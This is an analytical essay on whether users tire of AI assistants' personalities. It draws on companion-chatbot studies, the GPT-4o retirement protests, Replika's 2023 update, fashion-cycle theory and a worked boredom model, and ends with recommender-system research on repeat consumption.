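*A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships* found something closer to the opposite of the Mitsuku result. Over 12 weeks of interviews, 25 users of the companion app Replika described relationships that developed gradually, helped by the variety of things they could do with the chatbot. This is plausible, since variety also slows satiation with food and photographs. But interviews with people who are forming a relationship with a chatbot don't show how many others got bored and left.

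Many long studies of chatbots measure harm or benefit and don't settle whether the appeal lasts. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), for instance, 183 people either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social health, but people can tire of a chatbot, or keep enjoying it, without their friendships changing.

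In *User Perceptions of Extraversion in Chatbots after Repeated Use* (2022), Völkel, Schoedel and colleagues studied how much people differ in the persona they want. They gave 34 people three scripted chatbots for tracking stress, each for four days. One was chatty and used emojis, one was meant to be introverted, and one was in between. The chatty one was the favorite of 61.8% of participants, many of whom praised it as friendly. Others found it annoying or "over-friendly", and some disliked the informality and emojis that its fans enjoyed.

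Participants rated each chatbot only on the fourth day, so the study can't show whether its appeal was rising or falling. It does show why complaints about a persona are poor evidence of boredom. If about 40% of users would have preferred something else all along, a company will get steady complaints about its default, and different ones if it changes the default. Participants also wrote more per stressful event to the introverted chatbot (about 52 words) than to the chatty one (about 45), although the chatty one was the favourite. Völkel and colleagues suggest that people may have taken the more formal chatbot more seriously.

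An older marketing experiment suggests that people tire of some traits sooner than others. In *When Good Brands Do Bad*, Aaker, Fournier and Brasel (2004) invented an online photo service called Captura and invited people to test it for two months. Half of them saw a "sincere" website with soft colours, the greeting "Hello" and a sitting St Bernard as its logo. The others saw an "exciting" one with bright colours, the greeting "Hey!" and a jumping Dalmatian puppy. On day 45, Captura told half of each group that an employee had accidentally deleted their photo album. Three days later, it apologised and restored the photos.

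The researchers measured people's commitment to Captura on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Website | Day 22 | Day 47 | Day 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere, no mistake | 3.21 | 4.62 | 4.35 |
| Exciting, no mistake | 3.26 | 2.16 | 1.58 |
| Sincere, album deleted | 3.01 | 1.50 | 2.22 |
| Exciting, album deleted | 3.18 | 3.17 | 3.00 |

When nothing went wrong, commitment to the sincere brand grew and commitment to the exciting one faded. Aaker and colleagues compare the first to a friendship and the second to a fling. The deleted album badly damaged the sincere brand. The exciting brand kept the commitment it would otherwise have lost, perhaps because the mistake and the apology gave people a reason to think about it again. Each row has only ten people, so a second experiment could produce quite different numbers.

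If the pattern is real, "friendliness" may be too broad a term for what people tire of. The sincere website was the warm one, and people did not tire of it. Kirk and colleagues defined relationship-seeking as a combination of steady interest in the user, humour, displays of personality and claims of emotion, and their vector turned all of these up or down together. People may have tired of the performance but not the kindness. If so, an assistant could joke less and be just as considerate. A trial that varied the two separately could test whether users would be happier with such an assistant after a month.

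### Repeated phrases

People probably tire of a phrase more easily than of a trait. An assistant can be warm in many ways, but if it opens one reply in five with "Great question", someone who sends it 20 messages a day will read that phrase about 120 times a month. Users of the chatbot Mitsuku noticed when it repeated itself.

Companies do try to suppress such habits, perhaps in response to complaints, as with Anthropic's bans on "genuinely" and "honestly". But a complaint about a phrase doesn't show that the person has tired of it. They may have found it insincere the first time, or they may dislike it because readers now recognise it as a sign of AI writing, which is a nuisance for anyone who wants to paste the text into an email.

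A company could separate these explanations by comparing new and long-standing users of the same release. If people tire of a phrase, those who have used the assistant for months should mind it more than those who started last week. If the phrase was bad from the start, both groups should mind it about equally. If it has become known as a mark of AI writing, later newcomers should dislike it more than earlier newcomers did.

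Removing a phrase is also a much smaller change than replacing a persona. The effect may not last, since a model that can no longer say "genuinely" could start using another word just as often. The overused phrases might then change with each release while the assistant's warmth stayed the same.

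## Do users want a new personality or the one they know?

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT in August 2025 and removed GPT-4o, thousands of users demanded the old model back, and some started petitions. This seems to conflict with the second premise of the boredom hypothesis, that people who tire of a persona prefer a different one to the one they know. But the protesters were a small share of ChatGPT's users, and many of them objected to something other than the new personality.

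### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and some people had built their work or private lives around it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o during nine days that August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for practical purposes such as running a business. Some did both, and more than half fitted none of the study's categories. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others found GPT-5 less creative or less reliable, so even someone who never cared about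 GPT-4o's personality could want it back.

Many users also resented having no say. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% talked about users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. Posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not clearly more likely to express grief. Lai compares this to reactance, the tendency to resist when somebody takes away a freedom. Some of these users might have switched to GPT-5 voluntarily if OpenAI had left both models in the menu.

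The posts came from only 381 accounts, but the campaign lasted well beyond those nine days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 40% of the intelligible posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. Of these, 37% cited trust or a relationship with the model, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, and 29% users' rights, with up to two reasons counted per post. The shares are rough, because a language model coded the posts and Wu has so far checked its coding against a human's on only 200 of them. Even so, most of the posts that gave a reason cited something besides the model's style or the quality of its answers.

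Only 2.3% of the posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o. This is weak evidence of loyalty, because people who had happily moved to another model had little reason to use a hashtag for keeping the old one.

It's also unclear how much colder the newer models were. Users called them "robotic" and "soulless", but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) points out that no published study had tested whether they were right, and disputes that the newer models had less empathy. If the paper is right, some users may have been reacting to unfamiliar phrasing, or to the extra safety measures that, according to Fortune (2026), users blamed for spoiling GPT-5.2.

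### How many people kept using it

For about six months, paying users could choose between GPT-4o and its successors, and their choices are better evidence of their preferences than their posts. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune put the number of daily users at about 100 million, so 0.1% would be roughly 100,000 people.

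These people are evidence against the first premise as well as the second, since they were still choosing GPT-4o some 20 months after its release. They also far outnumbered the campaigners. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's sample belonged to daily users of GPT-4o, about 15 in 16 daily users never posted an original message with the hashtag.

The 0.1% figure may also understate how many people preferred GPT-4o. OpenAI did not say which group the percentage was based on. If it was all users, most of them could not have chosen GPT-4o, because only paying users had access to it. If, for example, one user in 20 had a subscription, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had a choice. Selecting an old model also takes some effort, so users with a mild preference for GPT-4o might have accepted the default.

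Whatever the right percentage is, nearly everyone had stopped using GPT-4o. We can't tell how many stopped because they had tired of it. Some presumably found GPT-5.2 more capable, and others never used the menu to choose a model. OpenAI said that complaints from GPT-4o's users had "directly shaped" the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it had added controls for warmth and enthusiasm. So some people may have left GPT-4o for a model that had become more like it.

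A company that brings back an old style after protests produces a persona cycle even if no one was bored. This matters for the hypothesis because users who want things to stay the same can cause a return to an earlier style as easily as users who want a change.

### New protests in November 2026

OpenAI's later model retirements drew similar complaints. Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026) reports that users protested on X after the company set 23 December as the retirement date for GPT-5.6 and made GPT-6.2 Sol the default. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior. Neither report gives the number of protesters, so they show only that some users objected.

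The people who mourned GPT-5.6 had become attached to a model from the same series that GPT-4o's defenders had found cold. They had probably used it for about six months at most, since OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* were still describing changes to GPT-5.5 in late May 2026. Either they were a different set of users, or some of those who disliked GPT-5 had warmed to its descendants as OpenAI changed the models and users got used to them. In the second case, familiarity was making people like the models more, contrary to the boredom hypothesis.

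OpenAI planned to switch off Standard, ChatGPT's oldest voice mode, in September 2025, but dropped the plan after complaints. One user quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI brings back Standard Voice Mode after ChatGPT users pushed back hard* still liked the voice called Cove after listening to it for over a year, describing it as "calm, neutral, consistent". Another complaint quoted in the article was that the newer Advanced mode often sounded over-acted, sometimes like a melodramatic stage actor.

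In July 2026, OpenAI released a third voice mode, GPT-Live. Four months later, it announced that it would retire both older modes on 11 December. *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month* (McNeal, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that nearly everyone who used voice was by then using GPT-Live and that voice use had almost doubled since its release. TechRadar's *‘I’m beyond disappointed because ChatGPT means a lot to me’* describes the people who objected as a small but very vocal group.

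"Nearly all" can still leave out a lot of people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* reports that more than 150 million people a week use features such as voice and dictation. If 100 million of them held spoken conversations and 1% of those had stayed with the older voices, a million people would be about to lose the voice they preferred.

The rest may have switched because they wanted a conversation without pauses, not a new personality, and put up with an unfamiliar voice to get it. InternetUA's *Мінус два режими* (2026) explains that GPT-Live can listen and speak at the same time, while Standard passed speech through a chain of three models and answered after a delay.

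The petitioners weren't against novelty. *Keep ChatGPT Standard Voice Mode & All 9 Voices Permanent* (2026) asks OpenAI to keep the old voices alongside GPT-Live and says it is not asking OpenAI to remove GPT-Live, so someone who uses the new voice most days could still sign it.

### What happened when Replika's companions changed

The companion app Replika provides the most detailed evidence of how people react to a changed persona. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, Replika removed erotic role play worldwide. Companions that had flirted with their users now replied "let's change the subject". In March, Replika let people who had joined before February go back to the earlier version.

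In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the update. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. The number of posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. The share of negative posts had not risen over the same weeks of 2022, nor did it rise after another Replika update in June 2023. This update in particular therefore upset users, and there's no sign that they dislike updates in general.

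The software the team used to label the posts was imperfect. When two of the researchers read 100 posts it had classed as sad, they found explicit sadness in 65. But 60 of the 100 linked the sadness to changes in the user's companion.

De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update. In one, 320 people read either that their companion was the same as before or that it had become cold and uninterested in them. Half of each group read that they could return to the old version. All participants then rated how much they would mourn the original companion, on a scale up to 100.

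| Imagined update | No return mentioned | Return possible |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

When a companion had turned cold, the option to return to its earlier version reduced mourning by 0.44 standard deviations, a moderate effect. The option increased mourning when the companion hadn't changed, perhaps because people wondered why the company was offering it.

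Another experiment, with 302 people, is closer to an ordinary model release. Those who imagined a companion with much better language skills rated their mourning at 21.4, compared with 13.9 for those who imagined no change, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. They also felt much more strongly that they had lost the original companion (45.7 against 18.4), even though they agreed that the new one was more capable. Mourning was far higher, at 40.0, among those who imagined a companion that could now love hundreds of other users at the same time.

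However, every change in the experiments was a rejection, an improvement in ability, or a new reason for jealousy. No participant imagined swapping a gentle companion for an equally affectionate one with a drier sense of humour, which is the sort of change a bored user might welcome. The participants were also predicting their feelings, and people predict their own boredom badly and may be no better at predicting grief.

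A later study by De Freitas's team included ChatGPT. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports that the researchers analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after the Replika update and the arrival of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% in the Replika communities and from 20% to 33% in the ChatGPT ones. The Replika half covers the same event as the earlier paper, so it is not independent confirmation. The size of the measured rise also depends heavily on the method, since the daily counts in the earlier paper imply a rise from about 25% to 38%.

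The rise for ChatGPT was about half as large as for Replika, possibly because most people on ChatGPT's forums use it as a tool. The difference could also be because OpenAI had announced GPT-5 in advance, whereas Replika changed its companions without warning and took away something people had paid for. De Freitas also warns that people who post on Reddit are more likely to be heavy users, and he expects the average person to react less strongly.

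### Do people switch to get a different manner?

If people often want a new persona, some of them will probably try another model or another company's assistant instead of waiting for an update. But people also switch for better answers or lower prices, and usage figures rarely show which reason applies.

Price can hardly explain the moves within ChatGPT, because subscribers paid the same whichever model they picked. Ability and the default setting probably explain most of them. GPT-5.2 was newer and was the default, and GPT-Live could do things that the older voices couldn't. Few people deliberately chose older models. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire two more of them, o3 and GPT-4.5, citing limited usage.

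Some people switch assistants because of personality, but those in the research on companions were trying to recover the personality they'd had before. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) describes users who responded to disruptive updates by writing instructions for how their companion should behave or by moving it to another company's AI. Users who moved would look to the company they left just like bored users who wanted something new. If the company responded by changing the persona further, it would drive away more users like them.

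Users could also easily mistake their own fading enjoyment for a decline in the model. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 22% of its discussions of models reported a change of personality within a single version. One user said that their companion felt "kinda...different" after a break. These users may have been right, since OpenAI has often updated a model without renaming it. But a user who was mistaken would ask for the old personality back when they already had it, and a company that searched its feedback for the word "bored" would miss their complaint.

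### Could people be bored and still protest?

The boredom and the protests may come from different people. A few users may be attached to a persona, while a larger number are curious about new ones or don't much mind. The share of people who feel attached seems small. In a survey of Americans and Britons that Axios reported in *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026), fewer than 10% of people aged 25 to 34 said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. The small number of people who stayed with GPT-4o also fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that everyone else wanted novelty, because indifferent users would have accepted the new default too.

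The same person could also be tired of a persona and upset to lose it. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 23% of participants liked their AI less over time but became sadder each week about losing it. Such people might protest when a company retires their assistant, then enjoy the new one more. Or they might get the old one back and hardly use it.

Finally, public complaints may misrepresent what most users want. Suppose that 20,000 of a service's million users are attached to the old persona and 200,000 are bored with it. If 10% of the attached users post a complaint and 0.1% of the bored ones post to say they're pleased, there will be 2,000 complaints and only 200 posts welcoming the change, even though ten times as many users wanted the change as opposed it. This could be true alongside either of the other explanations.

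It is easier to make these explanations fit the record than to choose between them.

OpenAI could test part of this with data it probably has. It restored GPT-4o for six months, so it could check how many of the people who complained to the company in August 2025 were still choosing the model in January. If most were, they were attached to the model itself. If most had stopped using it within weeks, they may mainly have wanted the choice, or they may have come to prefer the newer models.

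Testing whether people want novelty would take an experiment. A company could write a new persona for the same underlying model and adjust it until newcomers liked it exactly as much as the old one. People who had used the old persona for six months would then try each for a few weeks, in random order, and choose one. If 65% picked the new persona, familiarity would have made the old one less attractive, and if 35% did, more attractive.

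An even split could mean that users were divided or that none of them cared. Repeating the choice every month would help distinguish these. Attached users would pick the old persona every time, curious users would keep switching, and indifferent users would show no pattern. Over the months before retiring the old persona, the company could also ask a random sample of users how much they enjoyed it, then ask the same people afterwards how much they missed it. If those whose enjoyment had fallen most missed it as much as anyone, then people can tire of a persona and still miss it.

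## How can boredom produce fashion cycles?

Users who tire of one persona and prefer another might stay with the second, so the default won't necessarily swing back and forth. The best-studied tastes that keep changing are in clothes, music and names, and most explanations of these changes don't involve boredom. Some of these explanations apply only when a choice has an audience, which an assistant's default persona mostly lacks.

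### Fashion as a status signal

The German sociologist Georg Simmel argued in *Fashion* (1904) that the upper classes adopt a style to set themselves apart, the lower classes copy it, and the upper classes then drop it for another. A lady may give up a hat because her maid has bought one, even if she still likes the hat. Simmel thought that fashion requires both a wish to belong and a wish to stand apart.

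Economists later turned this idea into models. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler showed in 1990 that demand can cycle in a game between overlapping generations of players from different classes. Corneo and Jeanne (1994), in *A Theory of Fashion Based on Segmented Communication*, describe that result and add their own model, which they illustrate with cafés in a tourist town. Tourists want to sit among locals, who want to avoid them. When a café fills with tourists, the locals who mind most move to a little-known one. Other locals hear about it before the tourists do and follow. When the tourists find out, the cycle starts again.

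*Design Innovation and Fashion Cycles* (Pesendorfer, 1995) added a company that profits from the cycle. People use a design to signal what sort of person they are, and a monopolist sells it at a high price, then at a lower one so that more people can buy it. Once enough people own the design, it no longer distinguishes anyone, and the monopolist launches a new one that makes the old one obsolete. Under some conditions, banning fashion would make every consumer better off. Competition between designers can make fashions change less often.

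In *Fashion Cycles in Economics*, Coelho, Klein and McClure (2004) objected that Pesendorfer's story has too little to do with the facts. Status is also a poor explanation for styles that last. In *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012) simulated a population in which people copy those of higher status and drop whatever they share with those of lower status. Every popular style soon collapsed, so the simulation could produce brief fads but not a lasting style like the four-in-hand tie knot, which men have worn for over a century.

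### Being different, but not too different

*Back in Fashion* (Zajdela, Abrams and colleagues, 2026) found that women's dresses follow a cycle of about 20 years. The researchers measured hemlines, necklines and waistlines in roughly 37,000 images from sewing patterns and runway collections, dating from 1869 onwards (Northwestern University, *Bell-bottoms today, miniskirts tomorrow*, 2026). Skirts were short in the 1920s, longer in the 1950s and very short in the late 1960s.

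The model assumes that people want to stand out while still fitting in, which psychologists call optimal distinctiveness. When a hemline becomes too common, designers move away from it, but not so far that nobody would wear the result. Because a skirt can only get so short or so long, designers who keep moving away from recently common lengths eventually return to ones they had abandoned. The model also includes a time delay.

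Only five or six 20-year cycles fit between 1869 and the early 1980s, so the data allow only a rough estimate of their length. From the 1980s the pattern is less clear, because very short, midi and floor-length dresses were all in fashion at once. Similarly, if users can choose between a friendly and a cynical preset for an assistant, their tastes may spread out without changing the assistant's default personality.

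The 20-year cycle may also have another explanation. Shawn Grain Carter, a professor of fashion management who wasn't involved in the study, told Scientific American, in *The curious math that explains why fashion trends always come back around*, that a new generation of consumers who long for the past comes along every 20 years. If so, low-rise jeans can come back even if the people who tired of them never like them again, because the people buying them now are too young to have tired of them.

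Names may go in and out of fashion for the same reasons hemlines do. *Emily is so 2000* (Kish, 2021) reports on a Carnegie Mellon University model in which parents want a name that stands out but still fits in. Parents who find Emily too common might choose Emma, which is different but not strange.

### Could fashions come and go by chance?

Fashions can rise and fall even if people have no motive for their choices. In the neutral copying model, everyone copies somebody else at random, and now and then someone invents something new. For example, if each new parent picked a random baby born last year and used its name, some names would become common by luck and later die out by luck. This model is the null hypothesis for theories of fashion, as the coin-toss persona was for persona cycles, so we should consider it before crediting any of these motives.

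Acerbi and colleagues found that American names that rose quickly in popularity also fell quickly, with a correlation of 0.82, and that the correlation for dog breeds was 0.53. This differs from the neutral model, in which a name's prospects depend only on how common it is now, not on how fast it became common. Le Mens reports the same pattern for names in France and the United States in *How Adoption Speed Affects the Abandonment of Cultural Tastes*, and adds that expecting parents hesitate to choose names that have recently risen sharply in popularity.

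*Measuring frequency-dependent selection in culture* (Newberry and Plotkin, 2021) used records of 245 million Americans to measure how a name's growth depends on how common it is. Names given to about 1 in 10,000 babies grew by 1.4% a year, while names given to more than 1 in 100 shrank by 1.6% a year. This difference is strong evidence against random copying, and the pattern was similar in France, Norway and the Netherlands. The effect is slow, since a name shrinking by 1.6% a year takes about 43 years to lose half its share.

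The popularity of dog breeds rises and falls more sharply. Newberry and Plotkin reproduced this pattern by assuming that owners prefer newer breeds and that each breed's advantage shrinks by about 1% a year. *Cultural Evolution of Perfumes since 1900* (2026) found that perfumers between 1985 and 2004 tended to avoid the most common scents.

Not all the evidence supports a taste for novelty. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, found that a bias against new names could reproduce the Australian data. They used the number of babies given each name and did not track how each name's popularity changed over time. Such totals can mislead. Kessler, Maruvka and colleagues (2012), in *You Name It*, found that names can have the distribution that chance would produce even when chance has little to do with their rise and fall.

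None of these studies measured boredom from use. Parents rarely give two children the same name, so they can't have tired of a name by choosing it repeatedly. They may be tired of hearing it, or they may not want their daughter to be one of four Emilys in her class. Of these two motives, only boredom would also make someone want a change from an AI persona that nobody else could see.

### A contest between theories of music

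*Fashion and Art Cycles Are Driven by Counter-Dominance Signals of Elite Competition* (Klimek, Kreuzbauer and Thurner, 2019) tests three explanations against each other using almost 8 million albums from a crowdsourced database. It measures how similar 422 musical styles are by comparing the instruments on their albums.

Klimek and colleagues found signs of status-driven change only in folk music. Such change would occur if popular musicians moved to new styles to escape their imitators, and it would make the fastest-rising styles resemble the top styles five years later more than the current ones. The fastest-rising styles also resembled the current top styles less than other unpopular styles did, whereas the resemblance would be about equal if the next big style were a matter of chance.

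Klimek and colleagues concluded that outsiders succeed through counter-dominance signalling, which means opposing the dominant style. Their example from architecture is postmodernism, whose showy, useless ornament broke the modernist rule that form should follow function.

A bored audience could also produce this pattern. People who have heard too many electric guitars would welcome music without them, even if they resented no one. Klimek and colleagues did not test boredom as an explanation, and they acknowledge that theirs may not be the only one. They also measured a style's popularity by its share of new albums, which reflects what musicians recorded and only indirectly what listeners wanted.

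What they call a cycle also differs from a persona cycle. Disco gave way to synth-pop and synth-pop to house, but disco did not have to come back. A hemline can only rise or fall, so leaving long skirts behind means returning to shorter ones. An assistant's warmth can likewise only increase or decrease, but its whole manner, like music, can change in many ways. Users bored with a warm assistant might welcome a dry one, then an eccentric one, and never ask for the first again.

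### A model of boredom

Das Sarma, Gollapudi and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Fashion Cycles as a Social Choice*, built a model in which boredom alone can produce cycles. Someone repeatedly chooses between a few options, and their enjoyment of each one is

*u* = *v* − *αM*

where *v* is how much they enjoy the option when it is fresh, *M* is their memory of having used it, and *α* is how boring it becomes. *M* runs from 0 for something they have never used to 1 for something they use all the time. In each period, *M* shrinks by a fraction *r* for every option, and the option they use then gains *r*.

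Suppose an assistant has a warm persona with *v* = 10 and *α* = 8, and a plain one with *v* = 7 and *α* = 2. People like the warm one more at first but tire of it much faster. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real assistant. In the table, memory fades by a fifth each period (*r* = 0.2), and a new user always picks the persona they would enjoy more at that moment.

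| Period | Enjoyment of warm | Enjoyment of plain | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | Warm |
| 2 | 8.4 | 7.0 | Warm |
| 3 | 7.1 | 7.0 | Warm |
| 4 | 6.1 | 7.0 | Plain |
| 5 | 6.9 | 6.6 | Warm |
| 6 | 5.9 | 6.7 | Plain |
| 7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | Warm |
| 8 | 5.8 | 6.5 | Plain |

From the fourth period on, the user alternates between the two personas. The user's tastes, meaning *v* and *α*, never change, and neither do the personas.

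We can work out the long-run averages if switches are frequent compared with how fast memory fades. The memory of each persona then settles near the share of time it is in use. If the warm persona's share is *f*, the warm persona gives 10 − 8*f* and the plain one gives 7 − 2(1 − *f*).

With the warm persona all the time, *f* is 1 and the user gets 2. With the plain one all the time, the user gets 5. A user who always picks the current favourite will keep switching until neither is better than the other, which happens when 10 − 8*f* = 7 − 2(1 − *f*). This gives *f* = 0.5, and both personas then give 6. (With the faster fading in the table, the average would be about 6.3.)

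The user could do slightly better. Average enjoyment over time is *f*(10 − 8*f*) + (1 − *f*)(7 − 2(1 − *f*)), which simplifies to 5 + 7*f* − 10*f*² and is highest at *f* = 0.35.

| Policy | Time with warm | Warm gives | Plain gives | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warm | 100% | 2 | – | 2 |
| Always plain | 0% | – | 5 | 5 |
| Current favourite | 50% | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Best mix | 35% | 7.2 | 5.7 | 6.2 |

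Always picking the favourite doesn't give the best result, because using the warm persona now also makes it duller later. Das Sarma and colleagues prove that when memory fades slowly, counting the boredom twice and then picking the better option comes close to the best result. In the example, this means comparing 10 − 16*M* for the warm persona with 7 − 4*M* for the plain one.

Always choosing the current favourite loses little here, but it can lose a lot. Das Sarma and colleagues give the example of soda with *v* = 10 and *α* = 10, and water that always has a value of 1. Someone who drinks soda whenever it seems even slightly better than water will average little more than 1, while someone who alternates will average about 3. A company that gave users whatever they preferred this month could therefore leave them less happy than one that held back the persona they tire of most quickly.

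### Why boredom is not enough

A cycle needs recovery as well as boredom. Suppose *M* rises with use but never fades. The user in the table would pick the warm persona in periods 1 to 3, return to it in periods 7 and 14, and then use the plain persona for good. By that point, the warm persona gives 4.6 and the plain one is slowly falling towards 5. The user has got used to both personas, which has almost removed the difference between them, and without recovery the warm one doesn't become attractive again.

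*Mathematical Modeling of Trend Cycle* (Bae, Cho and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for whole populations by modeling a trend like an infectious disease. People who haven't joined the trend catch it from people who have, and later drop it. The trend can repeat only if some of those who dropped it become potential followers again; otherwise it rises once and dies out.

A cycle also requires that the user's enjoyment of the warm persona can fall below what a fresh alternative offers. If the plain persona had a *v* of 1, the user would stick with the warm one even when thoroughly bored with it, because it would still give an enjoyment of 2.

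Das Sarma and colleagues tried their model on weekly Google searches for songs and films. For a song such as *The Climb*, they set *v* to the peak number of searches and *α* to the size of the fall from that peak. Their estimates of *r* for ten songs imply that half of the fall took four to nine weeks.

This is weak evidence for the model as a whole. People may stop searching for a song because they have bought it or because the radio has stopped playing it, and the method counts both as boredom. The search data also begin at each peak and cover only the decline. Das Sarma and colleagues therefore did not observe the recovery from boredom that brings an old favourite back, and assumed that people recover at the same speed as they become bored.

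### When switching is not worth it

The best mix gives users an average of 6.2 points per period, compared with 5 for the plain persona. If users lose more than about 1.2 points per period on average from switching, they are better off with the plain persona all the time. For example, losing 5 points at a switch every fourth period averages 1.25 points per period, which is too much. For a company that simply follows the current favourite, the limit is 1 point.

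Das Sarma and colleagues left switching costs to future work, but a change of persona clearly has some. Users have to get used to a new manner and perhaps rewrite their instructions, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o suggests that a minority find the change much harder than most do. The company also has to train and test the new version.

Switching also becomes less useful when it is slow. If the company gives the two personas equal turns, longer turns leave users bored for a larger share of the time, and the average falls from 6 towards 3.5. It drops below 5 once a turn is long enough for boredom with the absent persona to fade by about 95%. If people tired of personas and recovered from them as fast as the model implies for songs, this would take about 19 to 40 weeks. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 64 weeks, although OpenAI adjusted its personality several times during that period.

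The car industry is a real example of costs slowing down a fashion. *Fashion, Styling, and the Within-Season Decline in Automobile Prices* argues that major model changes became more expensive between 1954 and 1989, so American manufacturers made them less often and cars gradually became less of a fashion product. Changing an AI assistant's persona may instead be getting cheaper. A company can alter an assistant's tone by editing its system prompt, so the change may cost the company little even when it causes users a lot of trouble.

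### Which explanation fits a default personality?

Status is a poor explanation for fashion cycles in assistants' personalities, because everyone gets the same default, so having it distinguishes nobody, and most conversations with an assistant are private. Berger and Heath (2013), in *Where Consumers Diverge From Others*, found in four studies that people avoid the majority's choices mainly in areas that express identity, such as music and hairstyles, and less so with backpacks or stereos. *Subtle Signals* (2012) found that fashion insiders prefer discreet markers more strongly when other people can see what they are using.

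Phrases that readers recognise as AI writing are an exception, because they become more embarrassing to send as more people use them. Status could therefore help explain why such phrases go out of favour, but not why someone planning a holiday in private would want a cooler assistant.

The wish to be different without being too different has the same problem when applied to users, but it might apply to companies. If every assistant on the market is cheerful, a company could make its own a little drier to stand out, as fashion designers do when they change a hemline. Competition between companies could then cause persona drift even if every user were content.

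Random copying normally involves thousands of people copying one another, whereas only a few companies set the personas of the leading assistants. But a new model may learn partly from responses that older models wrote, as OpenAI has said of its own training. Small errors in this copying could make a persona drift even if nobody preferred the change.

People can get bored with something even when everyone uses it and they have no one to impress or compete with. Das Sarma and colleagues prove that a society that picks one style at a time behaves roughly like a single person who gets bored, provided that people influence each other much faster than they tire of things. A company choosing one default for everyone is much like such a society.

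But everyone in their society starts using each style at the same time, whereas an assistant's users start at different times. Suppose the warm persona from the example has been the default for a long time. Fully bored users rate it 2 and new users rate it 10, while both would rate an unfamiliar plain persona 7. The warm persona's average rating falls below 7 only if more than 37.5% of users are fully bored. A service that keeps gaining new users may never reach that point, even if every long-standing user wants a change. If it does reach that point and the company switches to the plain persona, up to 62.5% of users will lose a persona they still prefer.

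We can use the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues to check roughly whether people tire of friendliness enough to switch. The friendly versions began with an 11-point lead over the plain ones. If a bored user would find a plain version as engaging as newcomers did, that user would prefer it only after the friendly version had lost its whole lead. At the trial's rate of decline, this would take about 65 sessions, or 13 weeks at one session each weekday, but the trial lasted only 20 sessions.

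## What have recommender systems shown about the demand for novelty?

The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues was too short to show whether people eventually tire of an assistant's manner enough to want a different one. Recommender systems, the software that picks which songs, videos or posts to show each user, produce records that cover millions of people over years. These records show that people want variety but also keep returning to what they know. However, almost all research on recommender systems is about the items a service offers, and an assistant's personality may be more like the service itself.

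### People often repeat their recent choices

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2014), in *The Dynamics of Repeat Consumption*, studied which things people go back to, using location check-ins, clicks on businesses in Google Maps, visits to Wikipedia pages and YouTube viewing. They imagined a memory that holds only a few items and counted how often a person's next choice was already in it. With room for one item, the history A A A B B B scores four hits and A B A B A B scores none, although both contain the same items equally often. Real histories scored well above shuffled versions. Radio playlists scored below their shuffled versions, presumably because stations space out repeats.

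How recently someone had chosen an item predicted their next choice better than the item's overall popularity did. Anderson and colleagues reported "no evidence of satiation". Some people may still have been bored, since someone who looks up the same restaurant twice may just need its phone number. But if boredom usually set in after one or two repeats, repeat choices would not cluster so closely in time.

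The American Marketing Association's *Being Alice* (2023) describes research by Kaitlin Woolley and Marissa Sharif, who found that consuming similar media in a row can make people want more of the same. They argue that the category comes to mind more easily and people then expect to enjoy it more.

Services can also gain from helping people find old favourites. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month experiment at Pinterest with about 12 million users in each group. When recommendations took into account whether people would return to what they had saved, clicks on previously saved items rose by about 1%.

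### When listeners return to a song

Music provides better evidence of boredom, because people play the same song many times and rarely for information. *Models of Dynamic User Preferences and their Applications to Recommendation and Retention* (Kapoor, 2014) analysed a year of listening by 957 users of the music site Last.fm, leaving out songs that seemed to come from automatic playlists. It estimated how likely listeners were to stop playing an artist, given how long they had been playing that artist, and how likely they were to come back, given how long they had been away.

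Listeners tended to stick with an artist at first but became more likely to leave over time. They often switched back soon after leaving. The chance of a return then dropped, and rose again after a longer absence. Satiation and recovery would produce roughly this pattern, although a simple satiation model lacks the initial period of loyalty.

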